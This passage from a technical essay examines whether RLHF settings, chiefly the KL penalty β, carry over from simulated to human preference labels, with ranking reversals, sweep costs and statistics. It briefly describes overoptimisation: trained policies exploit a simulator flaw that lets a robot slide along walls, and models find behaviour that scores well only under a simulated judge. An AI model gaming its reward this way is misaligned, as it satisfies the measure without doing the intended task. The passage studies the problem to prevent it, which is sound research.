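Separate tuning protects a ranking against changes in scale, but other changes can still reverse it. In the same study, whether reward-based or preference-based methods ranked higher depended on what the labeller compared. When Gemini Ultra compared single replies by the teacher, RLHF beat Nash-MD, the single-turn method that MTPO-τ extends, in 63% of comparisons. When it compared whole conversations, MTPO-τ beat RLHF in 59%.

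Shani and colleagues suggest that labels on single replies produced inaccurate preference models, and that Nash-MD did worse because it followed its faulty model closely, while RLHF stayed nearer the reference policy. If so, the methods' different KL distances contributed to the reversal.

Their second environment, in which a car dealer negotiates with a customer for the highest sale price, produced another reversal. When training used the actual price as feedback, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 58.4 and MTPO 57.1. When both approaches had to learn a model from preference data, RLHF scored 53.2 and MTPO 58.6. The 95% confidence intervals were only ±0.2 to ±0.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. A simulator that provides a perfect judge could therefore favour a method that does worse with learned preferences.

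Rankings can also depend on the base model. Ackermann and colleagues used the same gold reward model throughout, but PPO beat DPO in only three of their six comparisons:

| Task and base model | PPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 64.9% | 70.3% |
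| AlpacaFarm instructions, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% |

Only the first row averages several seeds, and the difference in the last row is small enough to be chance. But on summaries, PPO led by 19 points with the smallest Pythia model and trailed by 17 with the next size up, a reversal that is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the reversals may come from incomplete tuning.

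In further runs by Ackermann and colleagues, DPO did better than PPO when labels were scarce but worse when there were more. Simulated labels are cheap, so a developer might rank methods on 100,000 of them and then collect 10,000 from people. The ranking could be wrong for the smaller dataset even if the simulator imitated people perfectly.

Unequal tuning doesn't always favour the new method. When Ackermann and colleagues tested weaker penalties, they tuned β for PPO but left their own method at the default. Their method still won, and tuning it could only have increased its lead.

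### Predicting human verdicts

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested which easy-to-run measurements predict what people will think of a trained model. They trained language models using several reward models, collected human votes on the results through a public comparison site, and compared the votes with the reward models' scores on a set of automatic tests called Preference Proxy Evaluations. A reward model's accuracy on pairs that people had already judged was among the better predictors.

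This helps a developer choose a reward model but not β, because accuracy stays the same if every score doubles. A test would have to measure the size of the gaps between scores to help with choosing β.

Robotics researchers can directly measure how well a simulator predicts reality. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) ran nine navigation models in a simulator and on a real robot in a matching room, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of results, which they called the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. For success rates, it was only 0.18 at first. The simulated robot could slide along walls after hitting them, and the models had learned to exploit this. After the team changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

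The sliding resembles a bias in a simulated judge, because in both cases training finds behaviour that scores well only in simulation. The remedy resembles how Dubois and colleagues chose a rate of label flips that reproduced overoptimisation. Researchers adjusted both simulators until they matched some real results, which doesn't guarantee that they will match others.

For the models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, simulated win rates explained 83% of the variation in human win rates across methods, a correlation of 0.91. For tuning, the useful figure is the correlation across values of β for a single method, which can be very different. In the invented table, the simulator ranks the tuned methods perfectly, yet method A's five simulated win rates have a correlation of only 0.31 with its human ones.

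The AlpacaFarm paper makes a similar distinction. It warns, under the heading of "fine-grained development", that suitable hyperparameters differ between simulated and human feedback, and gives the KL coefficient as its only example.

### The cost of a human-judged sweep

Instead of relying on a simulator's β, researchers can train models with several values of β and pay people to judge them. At AlpacaFarm's price of \$242 per model for 805 comparisons (about 30 cents each), judging five models would cost \$1,210. That adds about 40% to the \$3,000 for the human training labels, which all five runs can share.

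805 comparisons are too few to distinguish models of similar quality. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error from n comparisons is 0.5/√n, which is 1.8 percentage points when n is 805. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of 2.5 points, so two standard errors is about five points. Even PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-1024 on human labels is slightly smaller than that.

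Telling apart two models that differ by three points, at two standard errors, takes

$$n = 2 \times 0.25 \times \left(\frac{2}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}200$$

comparisons per model. That costs about \$670 per model, or \$3,300 for five, which is more than the training labels. Even then, a true lead of three points would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 4,500 comparisons per model, or \$1,350.

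These figures assume independent comparisons. Three people judging the same pair of answers provide less information than three people judging answers to different instructions, so a larger test needs more instructions than AlpacaFarm's 805.

Developers can reduce the cost by having people compare the trained models with one another instead of with a fixed baseline. Suppose one model beats the baseline 53% of the time and another beats it 50% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first should beat the second about 53% of the time. Detecting this advantage at two standard errors takes about 1,100 direct comparisons and costs \$330. Detecting it by comparing each model with the baseline takes 4,400 comparisons in total and costs about \$1,340.

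A curve fitted to all the results can locate the best β even if some pairs of models can't be separated, because it uses the data more efficiently. Suppose there are five coefficients, each double the one before, and the middle one is best. Win rate is two points lower one step from the best value and eight points lower two steps away. A parabola fitted to the five win rates, with 805 comparisons for each, would locate the peak to within about 20% at two standard errors. If the true curve is flatter, the estimate is less precise, but a wrong choice also reduces win rate less.

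Chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. In the summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds. That probably overstates the variation in a sweep, because each seed also had its own supervised model and labelled dataset. Using the full 2.7 points and adding the error from 805 human comparisons gives an error of 3.2 points per model. With that much error, the parabola locates the peak only to within about 40%.

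Collecting 2,200 comparisons per model instead of 805 reduces the combined error only from 3.2 to 2.9 points. Splitting the original 805 between two runs with different seeds reduces it to 2.6 with no extra human labour. At AlpacaFarm's scale, where PPO reached its peak in less than two hours on one machine, extra runs are probably a better use of money than extra comparisons.

### Carrying over the KL distance

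A simulator can still shorten the sweep on human feedback if some other quantity transfers better than β itself. One candidate is the KL distance of the best simulated run, which a developer could match on human labels by adjusting β or choosing when to stop training. If the two kinds of labels differ only in scale, matching this distance gives exactly the right policy.

The gold-model experiments support this approach because a moderate error in the distance did little harm, but they used only simulated labels. The best distance also depends on the reward model's accuracy, so a developer who copies the distance from a simulator with unusually consistent labels will probably train for too long on human labels.

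AlpacaFarm offers only a cruder comparison, between stopping points. Dubois and colleagues found that PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps with both simulated and human labels, so the stopping point transferred to within a factor of two, much better than β did. The KL distances may still have differed, because the two runs used different penalties and reward models.

KL distances from a simulator need converting when the target task has a different number of turns. Shani and colleagues prove that the KL divergence over a whole conversation is the expected sum of the divergences at each of the policy's turns. A policy that diverges from the reference policy by 2 nats per turn therefore has a total divergence of 2 nats in a single-answer simulator and 20 nats in a ten-turn conversation. Keeping the total at 2 nats over ten turns would limit the policy to an average of 0.2 nats per turn. Nobody has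 tested whether the total or the per-turn divergence better predicts overoptimisation.

### Carrying over β relative to the reward scale

The developer can also convert β using the ratio of the two reward scales. To do this, the developer scores the same set of reference-policy responses with the reward model trained on simulated labels and the one trained on human labels. If the human scores have 1.6 times the standard deviation, the developer multiplies the simulated β by 1.6. This takes almost no extra work once the human training labels exist, and no one has to judge a trained model.

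Theory supports the conversion when only the reward scale differs, but it doesn't match AlpacaFarm's results well. Multiplying the simulated β by 1.6, the ratio estimated earlier from label consistency, gives 0.0032, less than a sixth of the value the team chose for human labels. If early stopping made the simulated β nearly irrelevant, no conversion could have used it to predict the value for human labels. The standard deviation of rewards also includes the reward model's errors, so an inaccurate model can appear to have a larger scale than its useful signal justifies.

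Methods that train on preference probabilities avoid part of the problem, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Shani and colleagues prove that, for these methods, the optimal policy's KL distance from the reference policy is at most 1/(2β). A policy can raise its chance of beating the reference policy by at most 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100%, so the optimal policy's penalty, which is β times the KL distance, can't exceed 0.5. At β = 0.005, this limits the distance to 100 nats. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, so β alone doesn't limit the distance in ordinary RLHF.

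Random label flips are also easier to correct with these methods. If a fraction η of labels flip, the earlier formula for the new preference P′ rearranges to

$$P' - 0.5 = (1 - 2\eta)(P - 0.5)$$

Randomly flipping a fraction η of the preference labels moves every preference probability towards 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so multiplying β by that factor restores the original solution exactly. If 25% of the labels are flipped, β should be halved. No single multiplier corrects Bradley–Terry scores in this way.

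This correction follows from the form of the objective, and Shani and colleagues did not test it. It assumes that the model of preferences is accurate and that labels flip at the same rate for every pair. People make more mistakes on close pairs and share some biases, so a developer moving to human labels could correct only part of the difference this way. Using it to correct for a simulator's own random flips would be safer, since the developer knows their rate.

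### Carrying over a range

The most cautious approach is to use simulation only to choose which coefficients to try in a short sweep on human labels. Dubois and colleagues did roughly this, and human evaluators found that PPO improved the model, so their range contained at least one good coefficient. But they also warn that the suitable range differs between simulated and human feedback, so a developer who copies the range from simulation unchanged could miss the best value.

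A better range would start from the converted β and extend further up than down, because too weak a penalty usually does more damage than one that is too strong by the same factor. The values also need to be far enough apart to cover a large error. Starting from AlpacaFarm's simulated value, a sweep of 0.002, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.06 would have included 0.02, the coefficient the team chose for human labels, and judging would have cost \$968. A sweep of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 would have cost \$726, but its highest value would have been a fifth of the chosen coefficient.

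If the best value is the highest or lowest in the range, the developer should extend the range and try again. In the multi-turn study, this would have meant testing MTPO-τ at about 0.001. With human judges at AlpacaFarm's prices, each extra value costs \$242, which is small compared with the \$3,000 already spent on training labels.
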